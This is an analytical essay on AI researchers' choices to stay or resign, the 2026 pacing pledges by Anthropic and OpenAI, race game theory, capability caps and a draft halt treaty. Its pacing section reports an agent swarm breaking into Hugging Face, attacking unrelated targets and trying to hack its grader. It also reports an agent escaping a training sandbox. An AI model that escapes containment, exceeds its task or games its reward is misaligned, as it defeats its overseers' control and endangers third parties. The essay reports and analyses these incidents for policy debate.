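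George's case also fits some AI employees better than others. It fits a pretraining researcher who opposes the race, as Coxon did, though such a researcher can usually find another well-paid job and so has less excuse than George. It fits Hubinger less well because he is committed to making AI safe, and staying at Anthropic may be the best way to do that.

Another problem with the colleague's argument is that he could use it on every candidate. Suppose ten chemists can do the job and all of them oppose the research. Each accepts because one of the others would otherwise take it, so the laboratory easily hires people who all wish it didn't exist. If all ten refused, it would have to close.

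### Reasons to leave

Many people feel that taking part in something wrong is bad even if it makes no difference. The philosopher Christopher Kutz defended this idea in *Complicity* (2000) with the example of the firebombing of Dresden in 1945. So many aircrew took part that no single airman changed the result, but Kutz held each of them accountable for what they did together. On this view, a pretraining researcher shares responsibility for the danger no matter how easily the company could replace them. It is hard to say where this responsibility stops, because a safety researcher at the same company also takes part, and so, in a small way, does a customer who pays for the product. It seems reasonable to hold people more responsible the closer their work is to the dangerous part and the better they understand it.

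Motivated reasoning is probably the most serious worry about staying. Bengio described it in himself, though he had far less money at stake than the staff of a company about to sell shares. On the day trading began, Palazzolo wrote in *Will Anthropic’s IPO Lead To An Exodus of Anthropic Employees?* that many of them were about to become millionaires, if not billionaires. Such employees should be suspicious of any argument that it is their duty to stay. Selling their shares would make it easier for them to think clearly and to leave, but they would then give up less money by leaving, and their departure would be less persuasive to others.

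The hope of having influence can also mislead people. James Thomson, who worked on Asia policy in the US government during the Vietnam War, described an "effectiveness trap" in a 1968 article. Officials who doubted the war kept quiet to keep their influence for when it really mattered, and then kept quiet the next time for the same reason. Coxon gave Time magazine a similar account of his colleagues, in a passage that Bengio quotes. He said they had accepted that the race was happening and decided to "put their head down" and make their own work as safe as possible.

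Respected safety researchers may also lend a company credibility, because their presence reassures customers, regulators and new recruits even when managers ignore their advice. But this depends on what they say. Hubinger's admission that Anthropic had no plan for superintelligence probably damaged the company's reassuring image more than most resignations would have.

Few people give up a fortune for a belief they don't hold, so when someone resigns and gives one up, outsiders can take it as a sign of sincerity without judging the technical arguments. The sign is strongest when the person knows a great deal, gives up a lot and explains exactly why they left. It is weaker if the company can say that the person was unhappy anyway. It can fail completely if the person has to hide their reason, as Joseph Rotblat did when he left the Manhattan Project.

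### Norms for the profession

People who decide alone whether to quit tend to decide late and under pressure, so a profession could agree on some norms in advance. The simplest would be for people to write down, when they join a company, what would make them leave. An engineer might promise to resign if the company hid a serious incident or released a model against its safety team's advice, and give a friend a copy of the promise. The engineer could still break it, but not without noticing. This works best with specific conditions, because almost anyone can explain away a promise to leave if things get "too dangerous".

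People who stay need to be able to voice dissent. In 2024 Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that OpenAI had made departing employees choose between promising never to criticise the company and risking shares they had already earned. OpenAI dropped the practice after the report. A norm of protected dissent would rule out such agreements and give staff a confidential way to reach the board or a regulator. It would still have to protect some real secrets, such as how to get round a model's safeguards. Marks and Hubinger disagreed in public, but they are senior and would easily find other work, so their example doesn't show that a junior engineer could safely do the same.

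Conditional pledges could deal with the problem of George's ten chemists. If a company has 200 pretraining researchers and can replace ten a year without losing time, one resignation changes nothing, but 100 at once might stop the project. Each researcher could pledge to leave if at least 99 others do. An outside organisation would keep the names secret until 100 people had signed, and nobody would give up anything before then. The pledge would have to cover several companies, or a rival could hire the people who left. The pledge would add a threat to the employees' July statement, which called for ways to slow AI development.

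Nobody could force the signatories to keep their word, though. If the pledge worked, the most worried people would leave, which might make the companies less careful once they had recovered from the departures. A walkout may also have to happen soon. Coxon told students at Stanford that they had about a year to contribute at the frontier companies before self-improving AI took over the work. If he is right, researchers will soon lose most of their power to slow a project by quitting.

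Social stigma is the bluntest of these norms. Its supporters compare AI with the tobacco industry, which many talented people now avoid because they would be embarrassed to work in it. Tobacco kills about 8 million people a year, while a superintelligence might kill all 8 billion people alive. Stigma requires no law, and it also affects people who have heard the arguments and ignored them.

But most AI employees don't believe they are doing anything terrible, and many are trying hard to do good. Calling them evil will sound absurd to anyone who knows them. Those who assume their work is harmless without looking into it are still partly to blame, but their fault is closer to negligence than to malice. Stigma would also drive out the most conscientious people first, because they care most about what others think, and their jobs would go to the careless replacements in the table. Those who stayed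 might become less candid, since admitting that they see a 10% chance of extinction would invite more abuse.

A narrower stigma avoids much of this. People in the field could refuse to respect anyone who breaks a safety promise, hides an incident, or sounds calm in public about a danger they privately fear. Coxon accused many executives and senior researchers of doing the last of these. Unlike a person's choice of employer, these acts are wrong whether the true chance of catastrophe is 10% or almost zero.

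## The 2026 pledges to slow frontier AI

A single researcher has little control over how fast a company builds AI, but the company can decide to slow down. In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI both slowed down in limited ways and asked for rules that would make their competitors do the same. They call this pacing, which means slowing AI development enough for safety work to keep up, without stopping development.

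### The 2023 letter and the 2025 statement

In March 2023, about a week after OpenAI released GPT-4, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking all AI laboratories to pause training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The letter called for governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories refused. More than 30,000 people signed, including Yoshua Bengio and Elon Musk. No leading laboratory paused, and Musk launched his own AI company, xAI, four months later.

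Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, still thinks a pause in 2023 made little sense. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) questions what anyone would have done with the extra time. The models of 2023 couldn't act coherently as agents or deceive people to any significant degree, so he compares studying their alignment to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. That is a fair point about laboratory research, but governments could have used the time to start on the inspections and legal powers that pacing now lacks, since that work didn't require more capable models.

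In October 2025 the institute issued a new statement, this time with conditions instead of a time limit. It called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was strong public support for building it and broad scientific agreement that this could be done safely and controllably. Over 100,000 people signed, including the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton and Steve Bannon, a former adviser to President Trump. The conditions made it clearer when the ban should end, but the statement did not specify who would decide whether scientists agreed.

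### The promise Anthropic withdrew

Anthropic had made such a promise on its own. Its first safety policy, published in September 2023, committed it to hold back more powerful models if its safety measures weren't good enough for them. In February 2026 it dropped the commitment to pause unilaterally. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told Time magazine that stopping would help nobody if competitors pressed ahead.

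Competitors could also have pressed ahead in 2023, when Anthropic made its promise to pause. Such a promise matters only when it is hard to keep, and Anthropic withdrew this one as it was becoming harder to keep. The withdrawal is probably the best single piece of evidence about how far to trust AI companies' voluntary pledges, including those that followed.

The employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* in July wanted ways for the whole field to slow down, and didn't ask any company to stop alone. Amodei used the same title two months later.

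### September: a pause at OpenAI and a plan from Anthropic

Amodei's first essay appeared on 12 September and gave two reasons for slowing down. One was recursive self-improvement, in which each generation of AI helps to build a better one. He wrote that this had been driving much faster progress since about the summer. The other was the July incident in which OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face. A swarm of agents had attacked targets unrelated to their task, sacrificed themselves for the group and tried to hack the program that graded them. The attack did little damage, but he worried that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the whole internet.

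Amodei proposed three steps. First, each company would give outside evaluators the same sort of access as its employees have, much as some bank supervisors work inside the banks they oversee. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. Finally, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Anthropic immediately committed to the first step. Amodei thought that even one or two extra years could greatly reduce the risk if researchers spent them on alignment.

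In September, OpenAI paused the training and testing of its most capable models after an agent escaped from a training sandbox, a closed environment meant to contain it. The company said the pause came "at a real competitive cost" (quoted in Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*).

Around the end of September, the heads of AI companies signed an accord with President Trump on superintelligence, which supporters called "morally binding". The journalist Casey Newton describes a conference in Berkeley a few days later where several speakers wanted to limit how intelligent AI systems may become (*Does intelligence need a hard cap?*, 2026). They seemed to think nothing proposed so far, including the accord, was enough.

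### What Anthropic and OpenAI announced on 30 November

The two companies published their next proposals on the same day. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) announced that Anthropic had put off pretraining its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. The delay was mainly to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model and that a thief could copy. He said that no incident had prompted the delay, and that Anthropic would extend it if the company wasn't satisfied by January.

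Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that Anthropic had also stopped releasing new frontier models to the general public. Constantin (2026) wrote in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* that the halt will last until the company has better filters for detecting misuse. More than 100 technical staff, including several of the most senior people working on capabilities, were moving to alignment, security and safeguards. The company had also found and fixed over 18,000 security problems in its own systems.

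The most novel measure is a 14-day waiting period after Anthropic trains a model that advances the frontier, during which it won't use the model for research aimed at making future models more capable. This is meant to slow recursive self-improvement by delaying a new model's work on its successor. Amodei called it an experiment and said the period might grow. He recommends 60 to 90 days for the industry (The Straits Times, *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*, 2026).

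The length of the wait makes a large difference. Suppose a company finishes a new frontier model every 90 days. A 14-day wait would keep its researchers from using the newest model about 16% of the time, and a 60-day wait would do so 67% of the time. With a 90-day wait, they would always work with the previous model. That model would still speed up their research, so even the longest wait would slow the cycle but not stop it.

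Amodei wants Congress to make a waiting period compulsory as part of a wider law. Companies would have to assess the risks whenever they began training a frontier model or using one internally. They would also have to undergo testing and audits and accept embedded evaluators. The law would also include a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement and a way to pace frontier development more generally. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that Amodei wants the federal law mainly to set minimum standards, so that states can pass stricter laws.

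OpenAI proposed limiting how capable AI becomes, while Amodei's waiting period limits how quickly it advances. In *People must remain in control of the future*, Sam Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, suggested shared limits on how far superintelligence may exceed people. A company would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each limit, and the limits could loosen as safety methods improved. They also wrote that they would rather never build superintelligence than build it in a way that gave up human control. As Constantin points out, they didn't say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

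### Perplexity as a limit

Limiting capability requires a way to measure it. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had suggested one on 22 November. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) argues for perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, taken after pretraining and before any later stage.

When a model reads a text, it gives a probability to each possible next fragment. Its loss is the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability it gave to the fragment that came next. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss, and can be read as the number of equally likely options the model is choosing between. A perfect predictor would have a perplexity of 1. According to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026), GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99, a perplexity of 2.7, and OpenAI's models began to solve open problems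 in mathematics when the loss reached about 0.76, a perplexity of 2.1.

Companies would promise not to go below an agreed perplexity until they could understand and monitor their models well enough. Pachocki also wants them to agree on ways to check one another's safety claims (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*). Perplexity has one clear advantage over the obvious alternative, a limit on computing power, because it would register progress that comes from using computing power more efficiently. A member of METR, an independent group that evaluates AI models, attributes much of the recent acceleration to these efficiency gains (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*).

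Replying for Anthropic on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) welcomed the idea, published Anthropic's own figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that perplexity has serious drawbacks as the basis for a limit. It misses much of what makes models capable because it doesn't account for reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model practises tasks and gets rewards for high-scoring answers. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same loss, about 0.904, but score 127 and 142.5 on a capability index that Anthropic uses, so nearly all of that gap must have come from later training.

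Kaplan also thought the measure would be easy to game, and that limiting only pretraining would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which "may be a more dangerous path". That could be true because rewarding high scores can teach a model to get them by any available means. The agents in the Hugging Face incident, for example, had tried to break into their own grader.

The companies' current figures aren't comparable, since each measures its models on its own private code. An outside body could solve this by keeping a secret set of texts and testing every company's models on it. The reinforcement learning problem is harder, so any workable limit probably needs several measures. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes three others: how much AI research AI itself performs, how well people oversee AI agents, and how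 a company divides its computing power.

### The cryptography findings

Anthropic and OpenAI also agreed to limit the spread of some discoveries. Their models had found weaknesses in cryptography, the mathematics that keeps messages and payments secret, and the companies had told the government. In a joint statement on 5 December 2026, they said they had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards to stop their models helping people develop new attacks. They said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public.

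The statement didn't announce a pause in the research. *The New York Times* had reported that the National Security Agency asked for one and wanted any further work limited to a small team coordinating with the agency. Shafi Goldwasser, a leading cryptographer, argued for careful disclosure but against slowing the research, because nobody can assume such discoveries will stay within one country or a few companies.

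Leo Szilard's campaign for secrecy in 1939 broke down because the Paris laboratory hadn't agreed to it. This time the two companies acted together, but they can't stop someone else's model from finding the same weaknesses. Secrecy therefore allows only a limited time, perhaps months, to replace the vulnerable systems. It was also much easier to agree on than a slower pace of development, since neither company loses much business by keeping secret a way to attack the world's payment systems.

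### Would each company slow down if the others did?

When two companies each choose between holding back and racing, the outcome depends on how they value the four combinations. The payoffs in the tables are invented. Higher is better, and Company A's payoff comes first in each pair.

In a prisoner's dilemma, each company would most like to race while the other holds back.

| Prisoner's dilemma | B holds back | B races |
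| --- | --- | --- |
| A holds back | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| A races | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

A gets 4 by racing instead of 3 if B holds back, and 2 instead of 1 if B races. A therefore does better by racing whatever B does. B reasons in the same way, so they both race and get 2 each, although both would have preferred the 3 they would each have got if both had held back.

In an assurance game, each company most wants everyone to hold back. It values overtaking a cautious rival less than developing AI safely together, perhaps because the winner might lose control of the AI it had rushed to build.

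| Assurance game | B holds back | B races |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A holds back | 4, 4 | 1, 3 |
| A races | 3, 1 | 2, 2 |

Now A should do whatever it expects B to do. If p is the chance that B holds back, A's average payoff is 4p + (1 − p) if it holds back and 3p + 2(1 − p) if it races. Holding back is better if p is above one half. If falling behind were worth 0 instead of 1, A would need to be at least two-thirds sure that B would hold back.

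Companies in an assurance game mainly need good evidence of what the others are doing, and may then keep to an agreement without penalties. In a prisoner's dilemma that evidence isn't enough, because each company would still gain by cheating, so somebody also has to punish companies that race.

Public statements are weak evidence about which game the companies are playing. Altman and Musk both responded favourably to Amodei's September essay, but a company in a prisoner's dilemma would also support a rule that bound everyone, since its payoff would be 3 instead of 2.

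Slowing down unilaterally is better evidence, because a company in the first game would never do it. OpenAI and Anthropic have both done so briefly, but OpenAI had an escaped agent to deal with, and Anthropic needed to secure its weights against theft anyway. Anthropic chose to wait 14 days while recommending 60 to 90 days for everyone, which fits either game, since it might be tempted to race or might simply not trust its rivals to wait. A company's choice would distinguish the two games if it could see its competitors holding back for a long time and still had the chance to overtake them, but no company has been in that position.

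A selfish company's willingness to hold back also depends on how much it would gain by winning. Suppose winning the race alone is worth k times as much as sharing the market safely, and racing adds a chance x of killing everyone, which is worth nothing to anybody. The company prefers to hold back with its rival only if k × (1 − x) is less than 1, so x has to be above 1 − 1/k. The added risk must therefore exceed 50% if winning is worth twice as much as sharing, but only about 9% if it is worth 10% more.

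Charles Jones's model suggests that an executive who is already rich may gain little from a second fortune. Such a person would be in an assurance game at the 10% to 25% risks that several heads of AI companies have mentioned. Shareholders who mainly want their company to beat its rivals may be in a prisoner's dilemma. Anthropic became a public company in November, which probably moves it somewhat closer to the prisoner's dilemma.

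Repetition can sustain restraint even in a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose each company holds back until the other races, and then races for ever. Racing first gains one point now and loses one in every later round, so it doesn't pay if the next round matters at least half as much as this one. Frontier companies release models often enough to respond to one another like this. But the threat of retaliation deters racing only if there are later rounds in which to retaliate. If the first company to automate its research might pull permanently ahead, its rivals would have no chance to punish it, and the temptation to race would be strongest as that point approached.

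### A model of the race

Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman studied a race of this kind in *Racing to the Precipice* (2013). In their model, several teams compete to build a powerful AI. Each team has a capability drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level, s, between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest capability minus safety wins. The winner's AI is safe with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

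A team gets 1 if it wins safely, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if another team wins safely, where e stands for enmity. At e = 1, a team thinks a rival's safe success is as bad as a disaster, and at e = 0 it doesn't mind who wins.

Suppose first that nobody knows how capable any team is, including their own. When all teams choose the same s, a team that cuts its safety by a small amount raises its chance of winning by that amount divided by μ. Winning instead of losing is worth e × s. The disadvantage is that with n teams it would have won anyway in one case out of n, and its AI would now be less safe. The gain and the loss balance when e × s/μ = 1/n, so the teams choose

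s = μ/(n × e)

or full safety if this comes to more than 1.

Now suppose that everyone knows everyone's capability, and that the leading team is ahead of the second by Δ. The second team can win only by cutting its safety to just below s − Δ, where s is the leader's safety level. If it stays behind, it gets (1 − e) × s. Overtaking doesn't pay as long as s − Δ is no greater than (1 − e) × s, so the leader can afford

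s = Δ/e

The table gives the average chance of disaster from these formulas when μ is 1.

| | Two teams, e = 0.5 | Two teams, e = 1 | Five teams, e = 0.5 | Five teams, e = 1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nobody knows any team's capability | 0% | 50% | 60% | 80% |
| Everybody knows every team's capability | 42% | 67% | 67% | 83% |

More teams and more enmity between them both make a disaster likelier. More surprisingly, so does information about rivals' progress, because when teams can see that the race is close, the leader can't be careful without risking its lead.

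This is awkward for Pachocki and Kaplan, who have just published figures that let competitors see where their companies stand. Pachocki acknowledged the competitive disadvantage but thought the need for shared safety measures outweighed it. The model does not include agreements, but nobody could check an agreement to limit perplexity if the scores were secret. Publishing the scores therefore seems sensible as a step towards a limit, though it may be harmful if no limit follows.

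The formula for the leader also describes Anthropic's position fairly well. Amodei thinks six weeks is "very substantial" because American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A leader can use its lead to work on safety, but once the lead is gone, it can be careful only if enmity falls or there is an agreement.

### "Better us than them"

Amodei defends building AI on the grounds that powerful AI is coming anyway and that its danger depends on who builds it and how. He thinks stopping is infeasible. He also thinks it is undesirable, because AI has great benefits and authoritarian states must not build it first. He believes AI can be built safely, and writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise.

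He also thinks Anthropic improves its competitors' behaviour through what he calls a "race to the top". When recruits choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, which then tend to become much more interested in the practice. He accepts that this works best for the leading company, and that being in the lead also speeds up the whole field.

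The argument resembles the one that brought many scientists to the Manhattan Project, and it depends just as much on facts about the rivals. RogerDearnaley, commenting on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), gives illustrative numbers. If things have an 80% chance of going well when Anthropic builds advanced AI quickly, but only 60% when somebody else does, stopping alone looks like the worse choice.

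However, Anthropic might stay in the race and lose. If it has a 40% chance of winning, the overall chance of a good outcome is 0.4 × 80% + 0.6 × 60% = 68%, so its participation adds 8 percentage points rather than 20. If its participation also speeds up the race, and this lowers the chance of a good outcome by 8 points whoever wins, the advantage disappears. Amodei says Anthropic's record supports its strategy on balance, but he doesn't give the most important number for this argument, an estimate of how much the company has accelerated AI.

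Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that the "top" in this race still falls far short of what safety requires, so Anthropic draws others into a race to superintelligence in return for modest improvements. Mowshowitz adds that a company can set an example from second place, and Amodei concedes in a footnote that this still works, though less powerfully. That seems to weaken the case for being first, since a close second would keep some of the influence while pushing the frontier forward less.

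Even if the defence succeeds, it justifies only continuing to develop frontier AI while others do. It is not a reason to oppose rules that would slow everyone, and Amodei, to his credit, asks for some.

### How much the pledges bind

In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (December 2026), the AI Futures Project, a group of forecasters, modelled Anthropic's six-week delay. Its median estimate was that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by 2 to 3 days, only about 5% to 7% of six weeks. Such a small effect is plausible, because Anthropic's smaller-scale research continues and other companies haven't stopped. The delay could still be worthwhile. If Anthropic uses it to make its weights much harder to steal, that benefit will outlast the delay, and moving 100 people to safety work may matter more than the 2 to 3 days.

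Another commenter on StanislavKrym's post, Archimedes, asked whether the delay was real, since Anthropic might have just finished pretraining some models and be spending the time on later training it would have done anyway. Jacob Young replied that someone inside would probably expose a fake pause after such a public announcement. That offers some protection, but only if an employee notices and is willing to risk exposing it.

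Embedded evaluators would be a better check, because they could look at logs to see whether researchers had used a new model during the 14 days, which nobody outside could tell. METR's first assessment of Anthropic, published in November, found that the company's models were improving about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, and publicly criticised its August risk report for understating the acceleration. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers go faster. Evaluators can verify a pledge under these conditions, but the public has to take much of their reasoning on trust.

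No outsider can yet punish a company for breaking one of these promises. Newton notes that real limits on AI's capability would require enforcement powers that don't exist, and that the American government has opposed such limits. Anthropic and OpenAI can each lengthen, shorten or abandon their measures, as Anthropic did with its commitment to pause.

This record partly prompted a statement that the Center for AI Safety organised on 18 November, which called Anthropic "not a safe AI company". It accused Anthropic of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first, and the organisers also cited the February decision. Over 1,000 people signed within a week, including the computer scientist Judea Pearl and the psychologist Steven Pinker. The charge of inconsistency isn't decisive, because someone can sensibly want a race to end and keep running until it does, but the charge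 is a strong reason not to rely on Anthropic's word.

### Competition law

Competition law makes a joint slowdown harder still. American law has banned agreements "in restraint of trade" since 1890, and an agreement between rival companies to delay their products may count as one, even if their motive is good. In 1978 engineers defended a rule against competitive bidding by arguing that low prices would lead to unsafe buildings. The Supreme Court rejected this argument, on the principle that an industry can't decide for itself that competition is too dangerous.

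Amodei acknowledges that some of the most useful kinds of coordination are "legally challenging" and need government support. A company can lawfully decide on its own to wait 14 days. Separate promises to respect the same perplexity limit are probably legally safer than a signed agreement, but courts can treat coordinated announcements as evidence of an agreement.

Congress could pass an exemption that covered only safety measures. Newton reports a reasonable worry that this would help the leading companies consolidate their power. OpenAI itself lists preventing concentrated power among the benefits of competition. If the government set the limits instead, companies would be obeying the law and would not need to negotiate with one another in private.

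### Chinese developers

None of these pledges covers a Chinese company. Amodei estimates that American companies' models are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026) estimates that the best downloadable model, which is Chinese, is only about three months behind the best models available to the public. If Chinese developers kept their current pace, a six-week delay by every American company would use up about an eighth of a 12-month lead but nearly half of a three-month one.

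Chinese developers might not catch up if American companies slowed down, because some of their progress depends on American technology. RogerDearnaley suggests that American companies have recently made it harder to train Chinese models on the outputs of American ones. Amodei wants to keep restricting exports of advanced chips, and Mowshowitz agrees with him that the United States can slow China in other ways and has time to take reasonable precautions. Together these arguments support a delay of some months, but not one of several years, which would require China to slow down too.

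### The charge of self-interest

Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial pressure makes AI more dangerous, but objects to letting the industry regulate itself. Anthropic was winning the race when Amodei, its chief executive, proposed slowing it. The company was also preparing to sell shares and telling investors that its potential market was worth $30 trillion. Quartz had made a similar complaint about an essay Amodei published in January, saying that the essay might be sincere but also presented Anthropic as the only company voicing its worries.

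The charge of self-interest fits some measures better than others. A rule that makes every company wait 14 days with each new model keeps the leader ahead, so the leader has a selfish reason to support it. A ceiling on capability stops the leader first and lets the others catch up. Strict liability rules and tougher state laws would also cost Anthropic money. Amodei opposes weakening existing liability rules and wants states to be free to go further than Congress, which counts somewhat in his favour.

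Anthropic's shares were up about 8% in early trading on the day Amodei announced the delay, so investors seem not to have minded. Share prices move for many reasons, but on this evidence it is hard to call the measures a great sacrifice. A selfish motive doesn't make pacing a bad idea, but it does mean that somebody other than the companies should choose the limits.

### An international halt

Some researchers think slowing down is far too little. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), by Aaron Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, contains a draft treaty to halt the most dangerous work. The institute has warned about superintelligence for over 20 years. Under the treaty, the United States and China would lead a coalition of countries that would stop large training runs until AI development could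 continue safely.

The draft treaty would ban training runs that use more than 10^24 calculations. GPT-4 took about 20 times that many by outside estimates, so companies could not train a model like it using the methods of 2022. People could keep using existing AI considered safe. Anyone with more than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, or the equivalent, would have to keep them in registered facilities where inspectors could monitor them. The treaty would also ban research that made superintelligence easier to build or the treaty harder to verify.

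This would address several weaknesses of the voluntary pledges. It covers China, it relies on inspection instead of trust, and governments would enforce it, so competition law wouldn't block it. In the prisoner's dilemma above, a penalty of 2 points for racing would lower the payoff for racing against a cautious rival from 4 to 2. Holding back would then be the better choice whatever the rival did.

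Scher and colleagues concede that the political will for such a treaty doesn't exist, and that advances in AI could undermine the treaty by allowing people to build dangerous systems with fewer chips. Inspectors would then have to monitor smaller and smaller computers, or governments would have to keep lowering the limit. The ban on research faces the same objections as Bill Joy's proposal, since it would restrict what scientists may study and publish, and a government could misuse the power to enforce it.

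The biggest drawback of a halt may be the delay to AI's benefits. If superintelligence would have prevented every death, a one-year halt would result in about 62 million additional deaths, or 0.8% of the world's population. Counting only people alive now, the halt would be worthwhile if it lowered the chance of extinction by more than 0.8 percentage points. A ten-year halt would have to lower it by nearly 8 points. Both thresholds are too high, because no technology would prevent every death from its first day and existing AI could keep improving medicine during a halt.

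Someone who puts the risk at 10% or more, as Evan Hubinger does, could easily think a one-year halt would pass that test if researchers used the time well. A ten-year halt is much harder to justify without giving weight to future generations. For someone who puts the risk at 1%, even a one-year halt would pass only if it removed most of that risk.

Amodei's plan also ends with international coordination, though he doesn't want a halt. So far the US and Chinese governments have taken much smaller steps. The White House announced in September that it would set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents.
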